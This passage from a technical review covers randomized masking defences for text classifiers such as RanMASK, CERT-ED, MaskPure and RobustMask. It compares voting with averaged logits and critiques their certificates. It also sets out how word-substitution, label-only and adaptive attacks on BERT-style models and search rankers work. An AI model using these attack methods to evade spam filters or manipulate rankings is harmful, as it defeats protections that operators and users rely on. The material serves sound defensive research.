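The certificates so far all rely on a vote, in which each masked copy contributes one label. To choose that label, a classifier like BERT gives every possible label a number called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative, and returns the label with the highest logit. A defender could instead average each label's logits over the masked copies and return the label with the highest average.

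Zeng and colleagues test RanMASK with both rules. In one experiment, accuracy under the same attack program was 13% with averaging and 69% with voting. Most of that gap probably comes from a weakness in the attack program, although the certificate covers only the voting version.

### How the two rules can disagree

If the scores are averaged, a single replaced word could change the result by making the base classifier extremely confident in the wrong label. In a 43-word text with four words visible in each masked copy, the replaced word is visible in about 9% of the copies. Suppose the text has two possible labels, and define the margin as the right label's logit minus the wrong label's. If 90 copies have a margin of +2 and ten have a margin of −30, the average margin is −1.2, so averaging returns the wrong label, while voting returns the right one by 90 to 10.

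Something similar happened in an image experiment by Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They combined three image classifiers, each trained by a different method to resist attacks. When they summed the logits, the combination classified 51.9% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the same attacked images, two of the three classifiers were right about 66% of the time on their own and the third only 48.8% of the time, so the third one's logits were often outweighing the other two. A vote among the same three classifiers reached 57.4%, even against the strongest attack the researchers could design for voting. (Three separately trained networks probably differ more than masked copies labelled by one network, so the gain for masking could be smaller.)

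Voting has a drawback too, because it ignores how confident the classifier is on each copy. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a label with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Suppose a film review has one decisive word, visible in 21% of the copies. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on those copies and 0.48 on the rest, which show only neutral words. "Positive" loses the vote by 21 to 79, but its average probability is 0.58, so averaging returns the right label.

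### Which averages have a guarantee

Averaged scores can have the same guarantee as votes if every score lies between fixed limits. Suppose each copy gives each label a score between 0 and 1. As in the proof for votes, an attack can affect at most a share Δ of the copies. It can change each of their scores by at most 1, so each label's average changes by at most Δ.

If each copy's scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, a label whose average exceeds 1/2 + Δ must keep the highest average. Voting is the special case in which each copy gives 1 to a single label and 0 to the others.

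If every score lies between a and b, the average changes by at most (b − a)Δ. Raw logits are unbounded, so this argument gives no bound for them, and the averaging version of RanMASK has no certificate. The defender can fix this by converting the logits to probabilities before averaging. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these powers over all labels. It turns a margin of +2 into a probability of 0.88 for the right label, and a margin of −30 into a probability of almost zero. The average in the earlier example is then 0.79, so the right label wins again.

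Averaged probabilities can give a smaller or a larger certified radius than votes. Both of these examples have 43 words, four of them visible, and two possible labels:

- If every copy gives the right label a probability of 0.7, the vote is unanimous and certifies six replaced words. The average is 0.7, which certifies only two.
- If 45% of the copies give it 0.99 and 55% give it 0.45, the vote goes to the wrong label. The average is 0.69, which certifies the right label against two replaced words.

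Kumar and colleagues, who worked with images and Gaussian noise, obtained larger radii by using the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. In their most extreme example, every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55, so the average stays at 0.55 however much the attacker changes the image. This reasoning doesn't carry over to masking, because masking the original text could never produce a copy that shows a new word, so the score of such a copy could be anything.

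The distribution of scores still helps a little with masking. At worst, the attacker reduces the scores of the highest-scoring share Δ of the copies to zero. If every copy has a score of 0.7, the average can fall by at most 0.7Δ, and the certificate covers three words instead of two. This resembles RanMASK's use of β but is valid for every attack, because it assumes the attacker can change the highest-scoring copies.

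Estimating an average score from a sample also requires a different bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound works for counts of votes, whereas scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers these, with

lower limit = observed average − √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

With 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 0.017 for the average score, compared with about 0.005 for the vote share when 95% of the copies agree. Certifying five words in the running example therefore requires an observed average score of 91.9%, but an observed vote share of only 90.9%.

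The defender can avoid the wider margin that comes with averaging scores by turning each score into a random vote, so that a copy with a score of 0.8 for a label votes for it with probability 0.8. The expected share of these votes equals the average score, and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to their count. The wider margin is therefore not a strong reason to prefer ordinary votes.

### How attack programs use the scores

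The attack programs in Zeng and colleagues' tests are score-based, which means that they see a number for each label as well as the label itself. They build an adversarial example in small steps:

1. Find the most vulnerable word, for example by hiding each word in turn and measuring how much the score of the current label falls.
2. Try a set of replacements for that word and keep the one that lowers the score most.
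3. If the label hasn't changed, move on to the next most vulnerable word.

TextFooler takes its replacements from the 50 nearest words in a table of word meanings, BERT-Attack generates them with BERT, and DeepWordBug misspells words by changing, scrambling or deleting characters. Trying 50 replacements for each word of a 43-word news item takes at most 2,150 queries, whereas changing five words with the same replacements could produce roughly 3 × 10^14 texts. A greedy search avoids trying combinations by keeping the best single change at each step, so it works only if the score shows which single changes help.

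A near-unanimous vote hides this information. Suppose the margin on every copy starts at 5, and each of three replacements lowers it by 2. With averaged logits, the margin returned to the attack program falls to 3, then 1, then −1, when the label changes. With voting, the share of correct votes stays at 100% after the first replacement. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of defences against word substitution, explains that the program skips a word if no replacement lowers the score. The program therefore never tries the three replacements together, although together they would change the label.

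Light masking makes votes nearly unanimous because the copies are similar. At a 5% masking rate, every copy of a 43-word text keeps 41 words visible. Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the votes on 1,000 AG News texts just before the TextFooler attack began. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote and rises as the votes spread over more labels. The average was 0.025 at 5% masking, 0.036 at 10%, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%.

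Assuming natural logarithms, one dissenting vote among 100 copies gives an entropy of 0.056, so an average of 0.025 means that more than half of the texts had unanimous votes. An entropy of 0.587 is about what a split of 73 to 27 would give, where changing one word can visibly move the vote.

### Results on AG News

Zeng and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News test texts and used 100 masked copies for each prediction. They also tested SAFER, Ye and colleagues' defence, which makes its copies by swapping words for random synonyms instead of masking them. Each cell below gives robust accuracy with averaged logits, then with voting.

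| Defence | Base model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 90% masking | RoBERTa | 42.7%, 55.1% | 30.0%, 41.1% | 45.4%, 57.5% |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | BERT | 47.3%, 51.9% | 38.3%, 46.3% | 39.6%, 51.8% |
| RanMASK, 5% masking | BERT | 13.2%, 68.6% | 25.6%, 63.0% | 23.4%, 77.1% |
| SAFER | BERT | 26.1%, 78.6% | 29.0%, 63.4% | 31.9%, 78.4% |

Without a defence, accuracy under TextFooler was 15.8% for RoBERTa and 5.6% for BERT.

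Voting gave higher robust accuracy in every case, but the gain was 5 to 12 percentage points at 90% masking and 37 to 55 points at 5%. SAFER gained 34 to 53 points, and its votes were the closest to unanimous, with an average entropy of 0.006. The gains are therefore largest where the attack programs have the least information to work with. (SAFER had a further advantage against TextFooler, since both used the same table of synonyms.)

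The choice of rule also reverses the ranking of the defences. Under TextFooler, RanMASK with a BERT base does 17 points better at 5% masking than at 90% if the copies vote, but 34 points worse if their logits are averaged. The strong 5% result with voting is unlikely to reflect real protection from masking, because a replaced word is still visible in 95% of the copies and no text can be certified against even one substitution at that rate.

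Zeng and colleagues also measured robust accuracy at a range of masking rates, averaging five training runs for each. With averaged logits, robust accuracy generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90%, with a big jump between 70% and 90%. With voting, it fell sharply between 5% and 30% and then climbed again up to 90%. Two opposing effects probably explain this. More masking lowers robust accuracy by dividing the votes and giving the attack programs more information, but raises it by leaving each replaced word in fewer copies. Someone who tested voting only at low masking rates might therefore wrongly conclude that less masking is safer.

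Li and colleagues report a similar gap for RanMASK at 90% masking, with 37.9% for averaging and 47.9% for voting under TextFooler. They limited the attack to 30% of the words and set a maximum number of queries. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. The voting results for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5% masking are identical in the two papers, which suggests they come from the same runs.

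A separate group found the same pattern with a different defence, which adds random noise inside the network and masks the words that most affect its output (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023, *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*). With BERT on AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 63.2% with averaged logits and 85.4% with voting.

### The exception on IMDB

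Averaging did better than voting under two of the three attacks on IMDB film reviews, where Zeng and colleagues used a masking rate of 30%. Robust accuracy was 23.5% with averaging and 18.0% with voting under TextFooler, and 22.0% and 17.0% under BERT-Attack. Under DeepWordBug, voting was ahead by 66.0% to 62.0%. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless state in the caption of their results table that voting gave the best result under all three attacks.

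This exception may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues describe test sets of 1,000 texts, but all the clean and robust accuracies they report for IMDB are multiples of 0.5%. This suggests that they used 200 reviews, in which case the gap under TextFooler would be only 11 reviews. Moon and colleagues found voting clearly better on IMDB with their own defence, so long reviews don't seem to favour averaging in general.

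### Does voting protect, or only hide the scores?

Zeng and colleagues recommend voting for deployed classifiers and averaging for research that tests defences. They consider it unfair to compare a voting defence with other defences under score-based attacks, because voting shows the attacker only labels. Li and colleagues give the same advice. Moon and colleagues also suggest voting as a practical defence, but they averaged logits in their main tests because voting "obfuscates" the attack by hiding the scores.

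The advice for testing is sensible as a warning, but a researcher who follows it tests the averaging classifier, which has no certificate, and then deploys the voting classifier. At 90% masking the copies vary a lot, so the two may well give different labels to the same attacked text. Robust accuracy with averaging therefore doesn't measure the voting classifier's robust accuracy or give a lower bound on it.

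The advice for deployment combines two separate choices: how to aggregate the copies' outputs and what to show the user. A spam filter could average its scores internally and return only "spam" or "not spam", so TextFooler would have no score to guide its word substitutions. Zeng and colleagues changed both at once, showing the attacker averaged logits in one case and vote shares in the other, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of counting votes from the benefit of hiding the logits.

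At 5% masking, most of voting's gain probably comes from hiding the logits. Suppose TextFooler has changed three words of a 43-word item and fooled the averaging version. All three changed words are visible in 86% of the masked copies, so most copies are close to the complete adversarial text. If the base classifier is wrong on most of them, the vote is wrong too. An attacker who can query a similar classifier with visible scores could use it to find such texts, then send them to the voting classifier.

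Since TextFooler reduced the averaging version's accuracy to 13.2%, the voting version's accuracy against this kind of attacker may be much closer to 13.2% than to 68.6%. Some of the altered texts would fail to fool the voting version, because hiding even one of the replaced words can restore the right label. Zeng and colleagues could have checked this by running the voting classifier on the texts that had fooled the averaging one.

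At 90% masking, the same three words appear together in only 0.03% of the copies, and 74% contain none of them. The protection at this masking rate doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. Part of the 5 to 12 points that voting adds may still come from hiding the scores, but these experiments don't show how much.

### Attacks that need only the label

Attackers can also do without scores. In 2021, Li and colleagues saw a lack of effective attacks on voting defences for text, but researchers have since developed many attacks that use only the returned label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an early label-only attack, which Zeng and colleagues cite as the kind that voting forces attackers to use. The attack first replaces many words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then keeps a population of such texts and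 repeatedly combines and alters them to find versions that still have the wrong label but are closer in meaning to the original.

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also begins with a random adversarial text. It restores as many original words as it can while keeping the text misclassified, then looks for better synonyms for the words that remain changed. The paper reports better results than earlier label-only attacks on eight datasets and two commercial services. *TextHacker* (2022) uses the history of its attempts to guide the search. According to *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries, and label-only attacks still generally swap single words for synonyms.

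A unanimous vote doesn't hinder label-only attacks. They change many words at the start, so they don't need to see a small drop in the score, and afterwards they only check whether the label is still wrong. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's robust accuracy to drop significantly against an attack that changes more than one word at a time. However, all three attacks they tested are score-based, so their results don't show how RanMASK would do against a label-only attack.

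Random masks make label-only attacks harder but don't rule them out. When the vote is close, the same text may get different labels on different queries, so the attacker may have to repeat each query several times to find out which label is more common.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can design an attack for it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes such adaptive attacks as standard practice for testing new defences, because defences that only make an attack's search harder have repeatedly seemed more secure than they were. In an earlier review, researchers broke thirteen published image defences with attacks tailored to each, although most of the defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks. The 2022 paper adds another case, in which defences that combined several models at random resisted the usual attacks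 but failed against one designed for them.

Devvrit and colleagues describe two ways to attack a voting classifier when the attacker has access to the individual models. The simpler one is to attack the summed logits and check whether the vote also changes. In the other, the attacker takes the models that still give the right label, picks the one least confident in that label, makes a small change to the input aimed at that model, and repeats this until the vote changes. For masked text, the attacker could draw their own sample of masked copies and look for a replacement word that changes the labels of the copies closest to changing.

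Huang and colleagues adapt attacks to their word-deletion method, RS-Del, in a similar way. Some attacks use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A count of labels has no useful gradient, so the researchers give these attacks the base classifier's probabilities, averaged over random copies. The averaging is used only to find adversarial texts, and the defended classifier can still vote.

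A fair test of voting against averaging would give the attacker the same information about the base classifier in both cases, including its logits on masked copies, and the same limits on queries and changed words. Researchers should run score-based attacks on the averaged scores, adaptive attacks on individual copies, and label-only attacks on the final output. They should then test every adversarial text they find against both rules, and count an original text as robust under a rule only if the rule classifies all of its altered versions correctly.

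The test should also relabel each successful adversarial text using several thousand newly masked copies, which would show whether the smoothed label had changed. An attack program that makes hundreds of queries will sometimes stop at a text that gets the wrong label only because of an unlucky draw of masks. When Moon and colleagues took adversarial texts that had fooled their defence and ran the defence on them 1,000 more times, it classified most of them correctly in each run.

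Such a test could also check RanMASK's radii. If an attacker changed five words of a text with a radius of five, and the attack still succeeded on a large fresh sample of masked copies, that would show the radius was wrong for that text.

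## How does masking fare against real attacks, including those outside the guarantee?

Each text that the smoothed classifier gets right has a smallest number of word replacements that would change its label. A certificate gives a lower bound on this number. A successful attack gives an upper bound, but a failed attack gives no bound. If a text has a certified radius of two and an attack changes its label by replacing nine words, the smallest number is between three and nine.

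### The gap on MNIST

Levine and Feizi measured both bounds for an MNIST image classifier with 45 of the 784 pixels visible. They certified a median of 8 pixels, and the Pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs, had to change a median of 31. Each output required classifying 10,000 ablated copies of the image, so they attacked only 275 images. They restarted the attack ten times on each image and kept the attempt that changed the fewest pixels.

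The attack also counted as successful if it made the classifier abstain, even when the correct label still had a slight lead. The figure of 31 is therefore lower than it would be if only wrong labels counted.

A large part of the gap arises because the certificate assumes the worst case, in which the base classifier misclassifies every copy that shows a changed pixel. With 45 visible pixels, this assumption limits the certified radius to 11, far below 31. When 31 pixels have changed, about 85% of the copies show at least one of them, but the average copy shows only 1.8. The base classifier evidently still gets many of the affected copies right.

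The same attack needed a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 22 to fool the best earlier defence. The relevant comparison for judging how tight the certificate is would be between the certified 8 pixels and the median of 31 that the attack needed against the same classifier. Levine and Feizi instead compare the 8 with the ordinary network's 9 and take their closeness as a sign that the certificate is tight, but those two figures describe different classifiers.

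### Attacks on three text datasets

Zeng and colleagues report how often each attack program succeeds but not how many words it replaces, so they don't give a comparable figure for text. Besides AG News, they attacked RanMASK on SST2, IMDB and SNLI. SNLI has 570,000 sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell below gives robust accuracy for an undefended RoBERTa model, then for RanMASK with voting.

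| Dataset | Masking rate | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 30% | 5.4%, 12.9% | 6.2%, 11.4% | 17.0%, 27.5% |
| IMDB | 30% | 0.5%, 18.0% | 0.0%, 17.0% | 48.5%, 66.0% |
| SNLI | 15% | 3.9%, 21.5% | 0.6%, 5.8% | 4.2%, 23.0% |

Masking helped in all nine cases, but in eight of them the attack still brought accuracy below 30%. Masking lowered clean accuracy by one or two points on SST2 and by 1.5 to 4.8 points on SNLI. It raised clean accuracy on IMDB by one or two points, although this may be only two to four reviews if the test set had 200.

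None of these classifiers has a certificate, because they all mask less than half of the text. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless write that they chose the masking rates for IMDB and SNLI to maximise the median radius on validation texts.

Some of the gains probably come from the vote, which gives attack programs little information to guide them when masking is light. When RanMASK averaged logits instead, its robust accuracy on SNLI was only 10.8%, 1.2% and 6.8% under the three attacks, compared with 14.2%, 1.8% and 20.3% for a model trained on additional adversarial examples. On SST2, this kind of training beat even RanMASK with voting under BERT-Attack, by 16.9% to 11.4%.

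### Why long reviews are hard to protect

BERT-Attack fooled the undefended model on every IMDB review that the model had classified correctly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reviews' length is the reason. By their count, the average review has 255 words and the average news item has 43, so an attacker has many more words to change in a review.

Length alone can't explain this, though. On AG News at 90% masking, RanMASK's robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for items of more than 50. On SST2 it stayed between 12% and 16% at every length. Zeng and colleagues point out that longer news items usually contain more topic words, some of which stay visible, while longer film sentences don't contain many more sentiment words. A longer review gives the attacker more words to change but may not give the classifier much more evidence.

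The attack programs can also change far more words than any certificate covers, because they keep replacing words until the label changes or they have no replacements left to try. Li and colleagues limited their attacks to 30% of the words, which would still allow 76 substitutions in a 255-word review. At 90% masking, the certified radius for such a review can be at most six words, and Huang and colleagues obtained a median of two on IMDB.

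If an attacker replaces 30% of a text's words, about 30% of the visible words in a masked copy will be replacements on average, whatever the masking rate. At 90% masking, fewer than one copy in 10,000 would contain no replacements, so the result depends on how well the base classifier handles partly altered text.

Heavier masking may still help on IMDB. With RanMASK at 90% masking, Huang and colleagues measured 53.0% robust accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.0% at 30% masking in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments differed in other ways. Huang and colleagues' undefended model kept 8.0% accuracy under attack, while Zeng and colleagues' kept 0.5%, and Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took longer than ten minutes.

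The Huang and Zeng groups both tested RanMASK on AG News with a RoBERTa base and 90% masking. Under TextFooler, Huang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.5%, while Zeng and colleagues measured 55.1%. Under DeepWordBug, the figures were 47.7% and 57.5%, respectively. Robust accuracies from different papers can therefore differ by about ten points even when the defence is nominally the same.

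### Masking improbable words more often

Zeng and colleagues rely on masking to disable adversarial texts by hiding some of the replaced words, so they worry most about masked copies that show all of them. Such copies are rare at 90% masking but common at 30%. At 30%, a 19-word SST2 sentence keeps 13 visible words, so if two words were replaced, both are visible in 46% of the copies.

To reduce this share on SST2, Zeng and colleagues used a BERT-based language model to estimate how likely each word was in its context. They masked improbable words more often, since an attacker is more likely to have put them there. A misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" would get a very low probability, so it would usually be masked.

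| Attack on SST2 | Uniform masking | Guided masking |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 12.9% | 23.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepWordBug | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The gain under BERT-Attack is a little surprising, because the attack generates its replacements with BERT, so they presumably tend to fit the context. On AG News at 90% masking, guided masking made no significant difference.

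The certificate doesn't cover guided masking, because the choice of masks depends on the attacker's text. Replacing a word changes how often the defence masks that word and may change how often it masks neighbouring words, since the language model scores each word in context.

An attacker could change the word before "superb" so that "superb" looks out of place, and the defence would then hide "superb" more often. The positive label can then lose votes even among copies that don't show the replacement, and Δ doesn't include these losses.

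Guided masking didn't sacrifice a certificate on SST2, because 30% masking provided none, but at 80% the defender would be giving one up. An attacker who knew about guided masking could also choose replacements that the language model finds likely, or that make important words look unlikely. The three attack programs don't deliberately do this, so a tailored attack might well reduce the gains.

### What one inserted word does to the proof

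Hamming distance requires texts of equal length, so an attacker can also get outside the guarantee by inserting a single word, such as by changing "I really like the movie" to "I just really like the movie".

If the defender cut every text to five words to avoid this, the text would become "I just really like the". Only the first word is still in its original position, so one insertion produces a Hamming distance of four. In a 43-word news item, a word inserted at the start could change all 43 positions, but the certified radius at 90% masking is at most six.

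The proof fails when a word is added because the masked copies no longer match. If only "I", "like" and "movie" are left visible, the original becomes "I [MASK] like [MASK] movie", while the lengthened text becomes "I [MASK] [MASK] like [MASK] movie". An ordinary classifier would probably label both the same way, but this isn't guaranteed.

If the defender deletes the hidden words instead of masking them, both texts give "I like movie". This is why CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues' random-deletion method, can certify a text against insertions. In one of their examples, an attack program called Clare fooled an undefended model by inserting two words into an email from Spam-assassin. CERT-ED labelled the altered email as spam with a certified radius of three edits, so the guarantee also covers the original email, which is two edits away.

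The shift in position is also a problem for Text-CRS, another certified defence. Its certificates for insertions and deletions limit the total distance that words may move. Huang and colleagues calculate that covering one word inserted at the start of an n-word text requires a limit of at least 2(n − 1), but the largest limit Text-CRS can certify is n. A 43-word text would need a limit of 84, but the maximum is 43. They conclude that for texts of more than two words, these certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion.

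### Masking and deletion under the same attacks

A masked classifier may withstand insertions even though its certificate doesn't cover them. Huang and colleagues tested this by attacking RanMASK and CERT-ED, both at a rate of 90%, with five programs. Clare and BAE-I can insert words, and the other three were those Zeng and colleagues had used. In the direct attacks, each program queried the defended classifier and saw its confidence. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 texts per dataset, first for RanMASK and then for CERT-ED.

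| Dataset | Clare | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 77.3%, 67.9% | 79.6%, 78.1% | 45.1%, 54.4% | 48.5%, 56.1% | 47.7%, 56.9% |
| IMDB | 85.5%, 82.3% | 81.9%, 71.1% | 52.4%, 55.3% | 53.0%, 54.0% | 45.9%, 49.9% |
| Spam-assassin | 95.4%, 95.2% | 96.0%, 94.9% | 93.5%, 94.7% | 93.9%, 95.5% | 92.1%, 94.3% |
| LUN | 93.8%, 95.3% | 96.4%, 96.6% | 88.8%, 92.4% | 90.5%, 93.9% | 90.5%, 93.3% |
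| SatNews | 91.2%, 93.2% | 91.2%, 91.7% | 74.5%, 83.3% | 80.7%, 83.5% | 80.8%, 81.8% |

RanMASK did better than the undefended model in all 25 tests, sometimes by a wide margin. On Spam-assassin, TextFooler reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 36.2%, while RanMASK's accuracy under the same attack was 93.9%. Masking worked much better on the emails and the two sets of news articles than on the film reviews, as one would expect, because the evidence in emails and news articles is spread over many words.

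CERT-ED had higher robust accuracy than RanMASK in all 15 tests with substituted or misspelled words, by 1 to 9 percentage points. When CERT-ED deletes words at the same rate as RanMASK masks them, a replaced word remains visible in about the same share of copies, so the difference presumably comes from the base classifiers. The ten-minute limit on attacks doesn't explain it, because CERT-ED runs faster, which gives attack programs time for more queries.

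Against Clare and BAE-I, RanMASK did better on AG News, IMDB and Spam-assassin, and CERT-ED did better on LUN and SatNews. But the difference in speed makes this comparison unreliable. On AG News, Clare made an average of 4,253 queries to RanMASK and 8,891 to CERT-ED, so CERT-ED faced a stronger attack.

On IMDB, most of the Clare and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK ran out of time and counted as failures, so its robust accuracies of 85.5% and 81.9% are weak evidence that it resists insertions. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either defence ran out of time, so the robust accuracies equal the clean accuracies.

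Huang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, which avoid this problem. They took adversarial texts that had fooled the undefended model and gave them to both defences. RanMASK's accuracy was only 1.6 to 4.3 points lower on the altered texts than on the originals for Clare and BAE-I, and 3.2 to 10.4 points lower for the other three programs. Insertions aimed at another model thus seem to do little harm to a masked classifier. However, this test is fairly easy, because the programs stopped as soon as they fooled the undefended model and were not searching for changes that would fool the masked one.

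CERT-ED did better than RanMASK in 18 of the 25 transfer tests, including all ten on LUN and SatNews. Judging by the percentages, five of RanMASK's seven wins seem to have been by about one text. On the Spam-assassin emails altered by Clare, for example, RanMASK appears to have labelled 54 of 59 correctly and CERT-ED 53. Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED did better in 38 of the 50 direct and transfer tests combined, although their printed results show 37.

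## Does the guarantee carry over to search rankers and large language models?

Newer systems often do more with a masked copy than label it. They may fill the gaps with a language model, delete the masks, or pass the result to a second model. The guarantee still holds if these steps use only the masked copy, but a step that also uses the hidden words breaks it, at least against arbitrary substitutions.

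The proof applies to any procedure that receives only the masked copy of a text. When the mask covers every replaced word, the original and the attacked text give identical masked copies, so the procedure treats both texts alike. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share Δ of the votes. A procedure that also receives the hidden words may treat the two texts differently even when the mask covers every replaced word, and one replaced word could influence every vote.

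Suppose an attacker changes "worthwhile" to "worthless" in "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", and a masked copy shows only "way", "spend" and "hours". A language model that fills the gaps from these three words produces the same sentence for both versions. Replacing the hidden words with synonyms from a thesaurus might instead put "valuable" in the original and "useless" in the attacked text, so the attacker's change would affect the copy even though the changed word was masked. SAFER replaces words with synonyms and still has a valid certificate, but only because it restricts the attacker to synonyms known in advance. The filling may be random, as long as the random choices don't depend on the hidden words.

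### Search rankings

A search engine usually collects candidate documents with a fast method, then sorts them with a neural network that scores each one's relevance to the query. A document's author may try to push it up the list by changing some of its words. *RobustMask* applies masking to this sorting stage. It aims to certify that no document ranked below the top K can enter the top K, whichever R of its words an attacker replaces. The certificate doesn't cover attacks that push a document down.

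The method trains a BERT model on pairs of masked documents to predict which is more relevant to a query. To rank documents, it masks each one many times, scores the relevance of each copy from 0 to 1, and sorts the documents by their average scores. The certificate compares the documents in positions K and K + 1.

The earlier bound for averaged scores gives a sound version of this certificate, because an attack can raise a document's average score by at most Δ. If document K leads document K + 1 by more than Δ, no lower document of similar length can overtake it. The next table gives the lead required for a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO, a collection of passages and real Bing search queries.

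| Masking rate | Words visible | Lead needed, one replaced word | Lead needed, three replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The published condition is far easier to meet, because it multiplies Δ by two further factors. One is 1/C(T, k), the probability of drawing any particular mask, where T is the length of the document and k the number of visible words. This factor doesn't belong there, because the proof already weights each affected copy's score by its probability, and those weights sum to Δ. For a 58-word passage with six visible words, the factor is about 1 in 40 million, so almost any lead would certify the ranking even against an attacker who rewrites the whole passage. That can't be right, because the attacker could paste in the text of the top result.

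The other factor, again called β, is the average score of the attacked document's affected copies. *RobustMask* estimates it from random positions, as RanMASK does, but the attacker chooses both the positions and the words, so the safe value is 1. The printed procedure also does not account for sampling error, and it returns the first budget that fails.

*RobustMask* reports certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method that assumes a known list of synonyms. It also reports certifying more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to 30% of their words, which is 17 words in a 58-word passage. With 90% masking, the sound condition would require a lead of 0.89 to certify that many changes, and such leads must be rare between neighbours in a ranking. The printed formula gives hardly any reason for a radius to stop at 30%, so the program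 may have used a different one. Either way, the proof doesn't support the published rates.

Masking barely lowered ranking quality, and this result doesn't depend on the proof. On 6,980 MS MARCO queries, the score for placing a correct answer near the top was 34.3 without masking, 34.0 at 30% masking and 34.1 at 60%, compared with 31.9 for CertDR.

*RobustMask* also tested four attacks on TREC DL 2019, a smaller set of queries with more careful relevance judgments. The figures appear as defence success rates in the heading of the paper's results table but as attack success rates in its text, and only the second label makes sense. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that moved a document into the BERT ranker's top ten.

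| Attack | No masking | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 92.9% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 11.9% |
| PRADA (word substitution) | 78.6% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| Semantic collision | 51.2% | 31.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
| PAT (inserted phrase) | 29.3% | 12.2% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

Judging by the percentages, each figure comes from only about 42 attempts, but the drop under keyword stuffing is too large to be chance. However, the certificate does not cover that attack, although the researchers treat it as word replacement. They inserted the keywords at the start of a document and cut the same number of words from its end, which shifts the position of every remaining word.

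With BGE, a widely used retrieval model, 90% masking reduced all four attack success rates to zero. This result is harder to interpret, because a ranker that no longer responded to most of the text would also resist these attacks, and the published comparison of ranking quality doesn't include a masked version of BGE.

### Filling the gaps before classification

RanMASK needs a base classifier trained on masked text. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) removes this need by filling in the masked words before an ordinary classifier labels the text. One BERT model, tuned on news text, predicts the hidden words, and another labels the completed copy. In their attack experiments, Gietz and Kalita masked 30% of the words in each of 11 copies. The filling model receives only the masked copy, so the method satisfies the rule, and their proof includes this step.

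The published radii, however, rely on RanMASK's doubtful substitution, since Gietz and Kalita state that they approximate β by p. The next table compares the two methods on AG News, with clean accuracy followed by the published median certified radius.

| Masking rate | RanMASK | MaskPure | Ceiling, 43 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 96.0%, 1 | 0 |
| 30% | – | 96.2%, 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2%, 1 | 96.2%, 1 | 0 |
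| 50% | 95.7%, 1 | 95.4%, 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 60% | 95.7%, 2 | 94.0%, 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5%, 2 | 93.1%, 2 | 1 |

MaskPure's medians exceed the ceiling, as RanMASK's do, which suggests that its program also returned the first failing budget. If so, the corrected median would be zero up to 50% masking and at most one word at 60% and 70%. No classifier can be certified against a replaced word at 10% or 40% masking. MaskPure's radius of one at 10% is therefore not a sign of efficiency, although Gietz and Kalita take it as one because RanMASK's lowest listed rate with that radius is 40%. The accuracies don't show an advantage for refilling either, but RanMASK used the stronger RoBERTa model in these tests.

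Gietz and Kalita's attack results help show how much of voting's apparent protection comes from hiding the scores, a question RanMASK's experiments left open. They ran MaskPure's vote in two ways, giving the attack program either the share of votes for each label or only the winner. Both versions return the same label for the same set of copies, so the defence is equally strong. Yet accuracy under TextFooler was 69.3% when the program received vote shares and 84.0% when it received only the winner. Under DeepWordBug, the figures were 79.2% and 87.8%. The extra 9 to 15 points therefore come entirely from giving the attack program less information. When both methods exposed vote shares, MaskPure was barely ahead of RanMASK, which reached 68.6% and 77.1% at 5% masking.

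### Why large language models are harder

A large language model can classify a text if the user describes the task in a prompt, but it is a poor base classifier for masked copies. Unlike BERT, models that write text one piece at a time usually have no mask symbol and read [MASK] as an odd string of characters. Tuning the model on masked texts would help, but *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that users often can't access a large model's parameters and that tuning one is expensive. Each certificate also takes hundreds or thousands of calls to a model that is slow and costly to run.

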